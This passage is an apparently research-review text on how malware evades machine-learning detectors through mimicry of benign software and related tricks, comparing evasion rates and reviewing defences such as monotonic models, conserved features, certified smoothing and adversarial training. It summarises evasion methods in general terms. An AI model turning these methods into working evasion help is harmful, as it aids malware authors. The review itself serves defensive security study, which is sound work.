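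In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) tested whether malware can pass for a particular kind of benign software. They collected 3,799 Windows programs in six classes (office tools, development tools, multimedia, security tools, administration tools and malware) and represented each program by the operating-system functions it imports. Their detector, which combined four models, caught 87.5% of the malware before the attack. Detection fell to 30% when the attack added 20 imports to each sample and to 5% when it added 50. Adding the 20 imports most common in the target category instead reduced detection only to 69%, and adding 20 random imports made no difference.

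Among the samples that evaded detection with 20 added imports, 99% fell into the intended category. This high figure was easier to reach because the attack always aimed for the category that the malware already resembled most. Even with random imports, 84% of the samples that the detector missed fell into that category. The results varied widely between the 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports, and each repetition tested only about a hundred malicious samples.

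In this attack, the attacker trains a generator on the gradients of a substitute model, which learns by copying the detector's probabilities for every program in the training set. Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the features and has representative data but does not know the model's internals. In practice, the attacker also needs thousands of scores from the detector. Their main results concern feature vectors. They also altered ten real files in a way meant to preserve their function, but do not report testing whether they still ran.

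### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

| Study | Files | Feedback from the detector | Check that the malware still works | Detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PDF | Score | Sandbox, throughout the search | PDFrate (copy), Hidost | 100% evasion on both |
| Dang and colleagues | PDF | Label | Sandbox, throughout the search | PDFrate, Hidost | 100% evasion on both |
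| Demetrio and colleagues | Windows | Score or label | None; changes assumed harmless | MalConv, EMBER | 4% and 21% still detected, with labels and 500 queries |
| Bostani and Moonsamy | Android | Score or label | 50 finished apps run; a few failed | Five academic detectors | 80% to 95% evasion with scores |
| Rando and colleagues | Windows | Score | None; changes assumed harmless | MalConv, EMBER | 60% and 37% evasion |
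| *MiniMal* | Windows | Label | Automatic comparison; 100 finished files run | MalConv, EMBER, MalGCG | 98.6% to almost 100% evasion |
| Dautartas and colleagues | Windows (mainly vectors) | Scores, through a substitute | None reported | Their own four-model detector | Detection fell from 87.5% to 30% |

Only the two PDF studies tested the malware throughout the search, so only their success rates count files shown to still work. Demetrio, Rando, Dautartas and their colleagues never checked whether their modified files worked. Their changes may well not have broken the malware, but Bostani and Moonsamy also used changes designed not to break anything, and some of their apps failed.

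The rates are also measured on different sets of programs. Bostani and Moonsamy counted only malware that the detector had caught before the attack, and the *MiniMal* experiments used only programs that all the target detectors had classified correctly. Demetrio and colleagues drew their 500 programs at random. MalConv had caught only 69% of the malware in their ordinary test, so it would probably have missed about three in ten of the 500 without any attack. After the attack it detected 4%, but the attack can't be credited with all of the other 96%.

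How easily a detector is evaded also depends on its threshold. Demetrio and colleagues set the EMBER detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 3.9% of benign programs, far more than a commercial scanner could tolerate. A threshold that gave fewer false alarms would generally make the detector easier to evade.

Three groups' results for Demetrio and colleagues' method show how much such choices matter. In Demetrio and colleagues' own tests, the EMBER detector caught only 14% of the malware at the setting that put least weight on size. The method evaded the same type of detector at most 20% of the time in Rando and colleagues' tests, and 43% of the time in the *MiniMal* tests. Against MalConv, these two later groups measured evasion rates of 58% and 91%, respectively. The three groups used different malware, benign material and limits on size and queries, any of which could account for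 the differences in results.

Comparing attacks within a single study avoids most of these problems, but the ranking can still depend on the detector. Bostani and Moonsamy ran several attacks against the same detectors. GenDroid, an earlier query-based attack, evaded Drebin 95.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for EvadeDroid. Against Sec-SVM, GenDroid succeeded only 14.5% of the time with an average of 336 queries, while EvadeDroid succeeded 85.1% of the time with nine.

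## Evidence from deployed products, competitions and criminals

Most of the success rates reported so far were measured on research detectors that the experimenters ran on their own computers. Commercial antivirus products combine learned models with signatures, cloud services and monitoring of running programs, and vendors keep changing them. An attack that evades a research model may therefore fail against a product, or work on only one part of it.

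### Commercial antivirus engines

Demetrio and colleagues tested whether their attack on Windows malware detectors also worked against commercial products. They took 200 malicious programs, added material from benign programs until the EMBER detector was fooled, and compared how the engines on VirusTotal judged the files before and after. Of the about 70 engines on VirusTotal at the time, an average of 46.6 flagged an original file and 34.5 flagged the altered version. Adding random bytes instead lowered the average only to 40.8. The researchers had expected most commercial products to be unaffected, because the attack changes only the structure of a program's file.

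They also reported results for nine leading products, without naming them. Four of the nine show how much the products differed.

| Product | Original files detected | With random bytes added | With benign material added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 93.5% | 85.5% | 30.5% |
| AV3 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| AV5 | 83.5% | 79.0% | 73.0% |
| AV9 | 67.0% | 54.5% | 16.5% |

Resemblance to benign software mattered a great deal for AV1 and AV9. Demetrio and colleagues suspected that some products used learned models as a first line of defence, which would explain the similarity to their laboratory results. Random bytes reduced AV3's detection rate nearly as much as benign content did, which suggests that AV3 relied partly on recognising the exact original file. The attack had little effect on AV5.

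Engines on VirusTotal are an imperfect stand-in for the products customers install. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* points out that the engines may run with different settings, for example without cloud analysis, so a customer's copy might stop a file that the VirusTotal version misses. Its tests also found the leading products harder to evade than the EMBER detector, and none of the attack tools tested could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size.

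Results from VirusTotal also go out of date. Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, ran the same tests on hidden Android malware at five intervals and found that the engines adapted quickly. A few adapted poorly and began to flag the original harmless app even when nothing was hidden in it. A falling evasion rate can therefore mean that a vendor has learned to recognise the test material rather than the malicious behaviour.

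### Eleven products in 2026

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, studied 11 antivirus products for Windows, ten of them commercial. It used 241,070 malicious and benign programs, and installed copies of the products instead of VirusTotal. For 93% of the malicious samples, detection depended on fewer than 20 bytes of the file.

This matters for mimicry because adding benign material to malware can lower a learned detector's score but does not affect a rule that flags every file containing a certain pattern.

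Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Demetrio and colleagues' method evaded the 11 products 9% of the time on average, ranging from 2% to 36%. MalGuise, another general method from earlier research, averaged 21% and ranged from 5% to 55%. When Yang and colleagues changed the parts of each file that the product relied on, the average rose to 84%, and they evaded every product at least 75% of the time. Their attack removes what the product recognises rather than making malware look benign, so it is closer to older ways of escaping signatures than to mimicry.

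The low figures for the two general methods may slightly understate how well these attacks can work, because Yang and colleagues tuned both on a model trained to imitate each product rather than on the product itself. The tests of whether the altered malware still worked were also small. Of 48 samples, 44 still worked after Demetrio and colleagues' method, 39 after MalGuise and 44 after the targeted attack.

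All these figures cover only static detection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a product might still catch the files when they run, or through analysis in the cloud. They also concentrated on malware whose detection depended on few bytes, which may favour the attacker.

Seven months later, they retested the altered files on the seven products that still allowed a fair comparison. The average evasion rate had dropped by about 7 percentage points. Windows Defender had improved the most, by 16 points. The products adapted much more slowly than Dell'Orco and colleagues had seen, possibly because Yang and colleagues kept their files in isolated environments, while vendors collect samples from shared scanning platforms.

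Yang and colleagues advise vendors to watch for files that look like probes and respond to them unpredictably, choose at random among several independent sets of patterns, and update signatures more often. They warn that some of these measures could reduce accuracy or speed, and they did not test any of them. Lowd and Meek had doubted that inconsistent answers would help a spam filter, because an attacker can repeat a question and average the replies. Choosing among independent pattern sets may work better, since an attacker would have to defeat all of them to evade detection reliably. Yang and colleagues do not report that any vendor has acted on their findings.

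### Cylance and the favoured game

The clearest public example of mimicry against a commercial learned model exploited a flaw disclosed in July 2019. The Australian security company Skylight Cyber found that the model in Cylance's antivirus product strongly favoured files associated with a certain video game. When the researchers added text from that game to malware, it usually passed as benign. SC Media reported that the bias came from Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms.

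The more accurate of Lowd and Meek's spam filters had the same weakness because it gave a few good words very large weights. Cylance had apparently created its large weight on purpose, for customers who played the game.

Skylight and Cylance disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, Skylight tested 384 malicious files, reported a success rate of over 83% and called its method universal. Cylance replied that the method got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Its internal tests gave a success rate of 50%. Skylight withheld some details but did not notify Cylance before publishing, so Cylance had no chance to prepare a patch first.

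Cylance released a patch on 21 July, three days after the disclosure, and installed it on customers' computers automatically. The company said it had added checks for manipulated features, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. It told the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that publishes warnings about security flaws, that it had fully fixed the problem.

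CERT/CC was more cautious in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because researchers had fooled neural networks in other fields. It had no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make tampering harder. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. None of these accounts reports a repeat test of the patched model, so we have only the vendor's claim that the fix works.

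### A weak component in Gmail

Outside researchers can rarely test a fix on a live product, but Google staff did so in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Gmail scans attachments. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail first checks signatures, then uses tools including a neural network called Magika to identify the file type and choose a specialised scanner.

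Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika, Google's file-type classifier, misidentify it 90% of the time, which could send the file to the wrong scanner. The attack is related to mimicry, but the file imitates another type of file instead of a benign program. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same model, so the researchers had full access to its internals and used its gradients in the attack. They measured success mostly on Magika alone and demonstrated evasion of the whole pipeline only as a proof of concept.

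Nasr and colleagues then hardened the model. An attacker with ample resources now had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the hardened version in Gmail, so the original figures no longer describe the product. The researchers wanted to stop the model being the easiest part of the system to attack, not to make it impossible to fool.

### Competitions between attackers and defenders

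Competitions remove one source of bias, because the people who attack a detector are not the people who built it. Microsoft ran a two-round competition for Windows malware in 2020. Defenders first submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%, and to decide within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs to alter and could query the detectors, which returned only a label. The organisers ran the altered programs to check that they still behaved like the originals.

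Five attackers took on three detectors. The organisers ranked each detector by the share of all the working altered files that evaded it.

| Detector | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| PEberus (winner) | 23% |
| needforspeed | 58% |
| Detector based on EMBER, supplied by the organisers | 94% |

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, a detector that combined diverse defences: several models trained on different features, a set of signatures, checks for material hidden in unused parts of a file, and a record of earlier malicious submissions. PEberus labelled a file malicious if any one of these flagged it, so an attacker had to evade them all. One model was monotonic, so adding benign material to a file could not lower that model's score.

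The design stopped mimicry completely in this contest. One attacker added content from benign files, guided by a genetic search like the one Demetrio and colleagues used, and got nothing past PEberus. But the needforspeed team, which had also entered a detector, got all 50 programs through by hiding the malicious content from static analysis. That team accounted for most of PEberus's 23% evasion rate, and without it PEberus would have looked almost impossible to evade.

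Needforspeed used 741 queries for the whole set because it first developed its attack on local models. Quiring and colleagues thought most of the attackers had relied on their knowledge of malware and hardly considered how the learned models worked.

A 2021 contest in which attackers had to get phishing websites past a detector with as few queries as possible had similar results. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied only on their expertise. However, the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Query counts leave out the time people spend thinking, which may be the larger part of the effort.

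In the Android competition held at the SaTML conference in 2025, the organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, ran the attacks themselves under fixed rules. They wanted to test detectors that serve as a first line of defence. In the first track, the attack was given the Drebin features and unlimited access to the detector's scores, and could change up to 100 features in a vector. In the second, it altered real apps without information about the detector's features. The third track had no attack and measured how well detectors performed over time. To qualify for the first two tracks, a detector needed a false positive rate of at most 1%.

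*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) won the first track and also relies on diversity. It runs two differently trained neural networks in sequence. If the first is confident that an app is malicious, DeepTrust uses that network's output. Otherwise, it uses the second network's output if that network classifies the app as malicious or an anomaly detector flags the app as unusual. If neither happens, it uses the first network's output. The table shows the share of malware that four detectors caught.

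| Detector | No attack | Up to 25 features changed | Up to 100 features changed | Real apps altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT (a network built for repeated retraining) | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust caught almost four times as much malware as Sec-SVM under the strongest attack on vectors, but it still missed four fifths of it. It did far better against altered apps, although it was not an official entrant in that track. Drebin failed against both attacks, so the difference in detection between the two kinds of attack depends heavily on the detector. Drebin was the easiest detector to evade, but it came first in the third track, which tested detection of new malware from the following years, with DeepTrust close behind.

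Diversity alone did not explain DeepTrust's result. In a separate experiment, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. When attackers could change up to 25 features, the adversarially trained network alone caught 31% of the malware. Averaging the two networks' scores reduced this to 21%, while running them in sequence raised it to 40%. They argue that averaging gives an attacker a single score to push down gradually. No attacker in the competition had studied the sequence and designed an attack against it, so the competition's ranking is weaker evidence about DeepTrust than Microsoft's contest was about PEberus.

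### Spammers and network attackers

Competitions show what skilled people can do, but criminals may have no reason to do the same. By 2006, companies were already arguing over whether spammers could defeat statistical filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that each company's answer matched what it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, warned that the trick worked. Process Software, which sold a statistical filter, said it had little effect, though the company agreed that spammers used it very often.

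Spammers were known to pad their messages with extra words, but whether this helped was disputed. Lowd and Meek had found the practice so common that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Graham-Cumming, who had written a statistical filter, reviewed the published tests and ran his own, in which adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. Feedback from the recipient's computer did let him find words that worked, but only after he had sent 10,000 messages to a single user, and blocking remote images in email would have cut off that feedback. Another group got spam past one filter by adding 50 common English words but failed completely against a second filter. Critics objected that the group's test messages lacked most of the header information that filters normally use.

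Graham-Cumming concluded that such attacks were "real, but either impractical or defeatable". His review covers what researchers could do to spam filters, but has no data on how much padded spam reached real inboxes.

Evidence about network attacks is also thin. In the abstract of *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) state that attackers were already using blending in the wild to evade intrusion detectors. They are more guarded in the introduction, where they describe attempts to skew the byte frequencies of attack code as the beginnings of a challenge, and cite as an example a publicly available tool that does this by adding padding. They expect attackers to adopt blending based on machine learning in the near future. The tool shows that attackers could use the technique, but Song and colleagues give no count of attacks that did. Padding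 is also much cruder than the blending attack that Fogla and colleagues had used to evade PAYL.

### Whether criminals need machine learning

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for cases in which attackers had used gradients or inputs crafted to mislead a model, and found none. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

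They also described Facebook's system for detecting spam, in which the first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning operates mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker who can fool that model gains nothing if an earlier layer stops the attack.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined alleged real-world attacks on machine learning and found that some were carried out by academics who meant no harm. The Cylance and Gmail cases also came from researchers. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks, and considers simple changes that need neither gradients nor queries the most practical threat.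 This makes gradient-based attacks a less likely threat but does not rule out crude mimicry.

The usual explanation is that criminals choose the easiest method that works, and malware authors have long been able to pack their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the content until the program runs. Needforspeed's success in the 2020 competition supports this view, since hiding the malicious content defeated every component of a detector that had withstood mimicry.

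But packing does not always work. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs with a common tool, MalConv and the EMBER detector scored the benign programs as more malicious than before, while the scores of the malicious ones changed little. Much of the packed software in the training data was probably malicious, so the detectors had learned to treat packing as a warning sign. Demetrio and colleagues expected packers not in a detector's training data to work better, but these take more effort to make. As defenders get better at recognising simple tricks, mimicry becomes relatively more attractive to attackers.

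Automation could make evasion easier by reducing the human work involved, which the 2021 contest did not count. Quiring and colleagues expected attackers to send queries more systematically as detectors became harder to evade. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026), which studies automated evasion of security software, still describes manual evasion as prevalent and automated evasion as not yet mainstream. This supports a forecast that criminals will automate, but it is not evidence that they have done so. Criminals might also use automation mostly for packing and other simple tricks, if those continue to work.

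The records are also biased towards attacks that failed, because an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. The 9,000 uncertain web pages were close to the phishing detector's threshold. A page that imitated a legitimate site well enough would have scored far below it, and no expert would have looked at it, so good mimicry would be mostly missing from the data that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. They asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

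## Tests of defences that change the detector

A vendor can change a detector so that resembling benign software helps malware less. Researchers have tried limiting the weight of each feature, relying on features that malware needs, preventing benign content from lowering the score, classifying several incomplete copies of a file and taking a vote, and training on examples altered by an attack. Each of these defences has drawbacks, such as missing more unaltered malware, flagging more benign programs, or taking longer to train and run.

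### Limiting the weight of each feature

An attacker who knew Drebin's weights needed few changes to evade it, because a few of those weights were very large. Demontis and colleagues therefore capped them. If an attacker changes *K* yes-or-no features of a linear detector, the score can fall by at most

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) ≤ *K* × max |*w*ₛ|

so, as in the earlier spam-filter example, capping the weights forces the attacker to change more features. Their version of Drebin, Sec-SVM, trains in the same way as the original but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the original and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

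Demontis and colleagues tested both detectors on about 121,000 benign and 5,600 malicious apps, with a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker with full knowledge needed fifteen changes to reduce Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%, compared with two for the original detector. Sec-SVM detected only slightly less unaltered malware than the original. A commercial obfuscation tool had little effect, and detection stayed at 90% or above.

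Demontis and colleagues chose the upper and lower limits on the weights by simulating attacks during tuning. The chosen limits allowed larger weights for features typical of malware than for features typical of benign apps. An attacker then gains more by removing features than by adding them, but removing them is more likely to break the app. They also tried a version that used only features from the manifest, which an attacker can't remove, but it detected much less malware.

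Sec-SVM did worse in later tests. EvadeDroid, an attack that copies benign code into malware, evaded it 85% of the time. Sec-SVM limits the weight of each feature so that an attacker has to change many of them, but a single piece of copied code can add many features at once. Sec-SVM therefore probably protects better against attackers who edit features one by one than against those who copy code.

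### Features that malware cannot drop

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features, meaning features that can't be changed individually without stopping the malware from working. In a PDF that attacks through a script, the path to that script is likely to be conserved. The absence of an author's name is not conserved, even if most malicious PDFs lack one, because adding a name would not break the attack.

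Hidost's features are paths in a PDF's internal structure. The older version, which Xu and colleagues had attacked, has 6,087 features, of which eight were conserved, meaning that the malware needs them. The newer version has 961, of which seven were conserved. When an ordinary statistical method was used to pick the eight most useful features of the older version, it picked only three of the conserved ones, because it looks for features that separate the training files, whether or not they are conserved.

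Tong and colleagues measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious PDFs for which Xu and colleagues' evolutionary search failed to find an evasive version. They found that the original search software computed the wrong features for the older version of Hidost. Fixing this lowered the search's success rate against that version from 100% to 84%. They then hardened both versions of Hidost by repeatedly attacking them, adding the altered files or vectors to the training data, and retraining.

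| Attack used in training | Older Hidost: attacks resisted | Newer Hidost: attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Changes to any feature in the vector | 62% | 70% |
| Changes to any feature except the conserved ones | 87% | 100% |
| The evolutionary search itself | 96% | 98% |

Leaving the conserved features unchanged in the simulated attacks also reduced the loss of accuracy. Both versions of Hidost still ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one at least 99.8% of the time, although the newer version detected somewhat fewer malicious files at very low false positive rates. Training on changes to any feature reduced detection more at those rates, probably because the simulated attacker could delete the harmful script itself, and the detector then had to learn to flag vectors that contained nothing harmful.

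Training against the evolutionary search gave the best result on the older version of Hidost, but it gave little protection against MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add. MalGAN evaded most of the detectors trained this way every time, and it never evaded those trained with fixed conserved features.

Conserved features were not enough on their own. A version of the older Hidost that used only the eight conserved features resisted the evolutionary search completely, but missed 11% of unaltered malware and flagged 4% of benign files. On PDFRate, an attack that hid the relevant keywords from the detector always evaded a model that used only conserved features. A model that used all the features and treated the conserved ones as fixed during training resisted the same attack 98% of the time.

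Hidost also has a weakness that retraining cannot fix. Both versions record only common paths, and some test files had their script on a path that neither recorded. The method is limited to yes-or-no features, and Tong and colleagues tested it only on PDFs.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

Mimicry usually works by adding benign material, so a detector is safe from it if additions can never reduce the score. A monotonic detector has this property. If *x*′ contains every feature of *x* and possibly more, then *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*). An attacker who only adds features, so that *x*′ = *x* + δ with δ ≥ 0, gets

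*f*(*x* + δ) ≥ *f*(*x*) > *t*

and the file stays above the threshold *t* however much the attacker adds. A linear detector is monotonic if none of its weights is negative.

The drawback of a monotonic detector is that benign features can no longer count in a program's favour. Suppose an ordinary messaging app has the five features that gave FakeInstaller 3.55 points, along with benign features worth −2. With a threshold of 2, Drebin would clear the app at 1.55. A monotonic detector with the same positive weights would give both apps 3.55, so it would have to flag both or clear both. Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter had the same drawback when it ignored good words. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites an earlier monotonic malware detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%.

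Because of this loss, Quiring and colleagues used a monotonic model as only one layer of PEberus. They also had to choose its features carefully, so the model counts how often certain byte patterns occur in a file and ignores what share of the file they make up. If 10 of a file's 100 patterns are suspicious and an attacker adds 900 harmless ones, the share falls from 10% to 1%, but the count stays at 10.

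*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives a general form of this requirement. A detector can get a guarantee either by using only features that are hard for an attacker to change, with any kind of model, or by combining a monotonic model with features that an attacker can only increase. The paper also presents ERDALT, a method that learns to transform existing features while it trains the monotonic model.

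Herzog and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy with a differently designed detector, MalSets. Drebin and many neural networks start by adding up contributions from all of an app's features, which lets benign features cancel malicious ones. MalSets instead converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position. If an app's two features become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the result is (0.9, 0.3). Adding a benign feature with the numbers (−0.5, 0.2) would lower the first position of a sum from 1.1 to 0.6, but it leaves the maximums at (0.9, 0.3). A monotonic function then turns these maximums into a score.

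Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on Android apps from a 30-month period, with regular retraining. None of the five types of attack ever evaded it, and it had the best overall accuracy under attack. No other detector tested did better both with and without attacks. The lack of evasion follows from the design, because all five types of attack only added code. The accuracy is more informative because it suggests that a monotonic detector need not be much worse than others on unaltered apps.

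The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues excluded attackers who remove or hide features, but needforspeed, the most successful team against PEberus, used such methods. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) used 3,461 malicious PDFs to compare monotonic models with models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions. The monotonic models had stronger guarantees against insertions, but the others resisted attacks better when the attacker could make any change.

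### Guarantees from incomplete copies

Another kind of guarantee, called a certificate, is that no change below a certain size, whatever its type, can alter the detector's result. To provide this, a method called smoothing has the detector make many incomplete copies of a file, classify each one and take a majority vote. A small change is missing from most of the copies, so it can affect only a few votes.

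*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists three earlier malware detectors with certificates. One certificate covers changed patches and appended bytes, another covers a single continuous stretch of altered bytes, and the third covers limited changes to PDF files. A certified detector is therefore guaranteed to withstand only the changes its certificate describes.

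DRSM, which is designed for changes to one continuous stretch of bytes, classifies windows of a file separately with a version of MalConv and takes a majority vote. Suppose it divides a file into 20 windows, and 16 of them vote "malicious". A stretch of altered bytes no longer than four windows can touch at most five windows. Even if all five switched from "malicious" to "benign", the file would still be flagged by 11 votes to 9. However, each vote uses only a twentieth of the file, which may be too little to recognise the malware. This reasoning also assumes that the other bytes stay where they are, but inserting material near the start of a file would shift everything after it.

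Deleting bytes at random avoids that problem. If the detector deletes each byte with probability ψ, there is a chance of ψʳ that it deletes all *r* bytes an attacker has inserted, leaving only material from the original file. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a random copy of the original is labelled malicious, then

*p*(*x*′) ≥ ψʳ × *p*(*x*)

With ψ = 0.99 and *p*(*x*) = 0.99, the right-hand side stays above one half for up to 67 inserted bytes. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends this kind of certificate to deletion rates that vary between files. Its bounds depend only on *p*(*x*) and the longest sequence of bytes that the original and altered files share in the same order.

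Mimicry attacks on Windows programs add far more than 67 bytes. Demetrio and colleagues' attack on the EMBER detector added hundreds of kilobytes. With this simple bound, protecting against about 6,800 inserted bytes would mean deleting 99.99% of the file, leaving about 200 bytes of a two-megabyte program. A larger guarantee leaves the detector less of the file to examine, so certificates of this kind offer little protection against attackers who can pad files freely.

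Giri and colleagues apply the idea to features instead of bytes. They divide the 2,381 features of the EMBER detector into groups of about 50, then make 50 copies of each file's vector. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add random noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They derive a certificate from the share of votes for the winning label, with a margin for sampling error. With only 50 votes, the usual 95% margin allows the true share to be as low as 93% even if every copy is labelled malicious. They report that the smoothed detector withstood programs altered by an automatic code-rewriting tool better than an ordinary detector did.

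However, at this setting a change to one group of features shows up in about 80% of the copies, and in the worst case all of those votes could flip. The votes alone therefore can't guarantee protection against even one altered group unless the copies leave out more than half of the groups. The certificate is better read as a sign that the label is stable under random changes than as protection against a deliberate attack.

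### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training makes no assumption about which features matter. Formally, it looks for the detector settings θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training example with the correct label *y*, Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions an attacker could make, and *L* is a penalty that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. The inner part finds the altered version with the highest penalty. The outer part adjusts the detector to lower the average, E, of these penalties over the training examples.

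The inner part is too large to solve exactly, because there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to change exactly ten of 10,000 yes-or-no features. Training therefore uses a particular attack to look for a bad case, and hardens the detector only against what that attack finds. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had the same limitation, since they adapted only to the good words that the defenders had put in the training data.

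Jafari and Shameli-Sendi included two adversarially trained networks in their comparison of Android detectors. AT-rFGSM was trained against one gradient attack, and AT-MaxMA against a mixture of attacks. The table shows how often σ-binary, the strongest attack in the comparison, evaded each network, and how well each network performed without an attack.

| | No defence | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA |
|---|---|---|---|
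| Evasion with up to 10 changes | 94.75% | 51.35% | 23.32% |
| Evasion with up to 50 changes | 100% | 92.01% | 65.17% |
| Evasion with no limit | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% |
| Benign apps wrongly flagged, no attack | 3.13% | 6.45% | 9.61% |
| Malware missed, no attack | 2.13% | 1.13% | 0.77% |

Adversarial training helped considerably when the attacker could make only a few changes, but hardly at all when there was no limit. Training on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) gave better protection than training on a single attack, but also caused more false alarms. Of 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, the undefended network would catch 98 malicious apps and wrongly flag 28 benign ones, while AT-MaxMA would catch 99 and wrongly flag 86. Almost half of AT-MaxMA's warnings would therefore be false.

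Some of the protection may come from these networks flagging more apps of every kind. An undefended network with a lower threshold would also be harder to evade. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not compare the networks at equal false positive rates, so their figures don't show how much of the protection comes from flagging more apps.

### Better attacks to train against

If the result depends on the attack used in training, defenders should train against a better one. McFadden and colleagues tested this in *REPLICANT* with an attack of the same name, which uses trial and error to learn a general policy for choosing which pieces of benign code to add to an Android app. For hardening, they let the attack see the detector's scores, since a defender has full access to its own model. They ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining on seven detectors. They did the same with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack,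 which works out the best additions for each app separately, and then tested every hardened detector against both attacks. The table shows the average evasion rates.

| Attack used in training | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by Pierazzi and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, the detectors hardened with REPLICANT resisted both attacks better, including the one they had not trained on. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of REPLICANT's attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack always makes the choice that looks best at the time, so it keeps using the same few pieces of code. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it is learning, and the detector trains on all the successful ones. Results varied widely, however, and Pierazzi and colleagues' attack still evaded one neural network hardened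 with REPLICANT 51% of the time.

Hardening lowered the detectors' average accuracy on unaltered apps. McFadden and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the first month after training, the average F1 was 80.4 for the original detectors, 77.3 for those hardened with Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, and 74.8 for those hardened with REPLICANT. Sec-SVM's score fell the most, from 78.7 to 60.8 after hardening with REPLICANT.

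In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of their collection of benign code, to test attacks that use code the defender has never seen. REPLICANT evaded these detectors 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% when it could use the whole collection. Real attackers can take code from any benign app, so the evasion rate against a deployed detector would probably be closer to the second figure unless the vendor kept retraining the detector on new material.

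### Robustness while malware changes

Vendors have to retrain anyway, because both malware and benign software change. McFadden and colleagues' undefended detectors had an average F1 of only 26.7 over the three years after training. Updating a detector usually means labelling a few new samples and training on them, but this can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues measured the effect by labelling the 400 apps each month that the detector was least certain about.

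| Training | Average F1 over three years | Average evasion rate over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, then monthly updates that include attacked examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates restored much of the accuracy but weakened the hardening, while updates that included attacked examples preserved both. The very low evasion rates are too favourable to the defender, because the attack in this experiment kept the policy it learned at the start and never adapted to the updated detectors. In the earlier test, when REPLICANT could learn against the hardened detectors, it evaded them 9.9% of the time rather than 0.1%.

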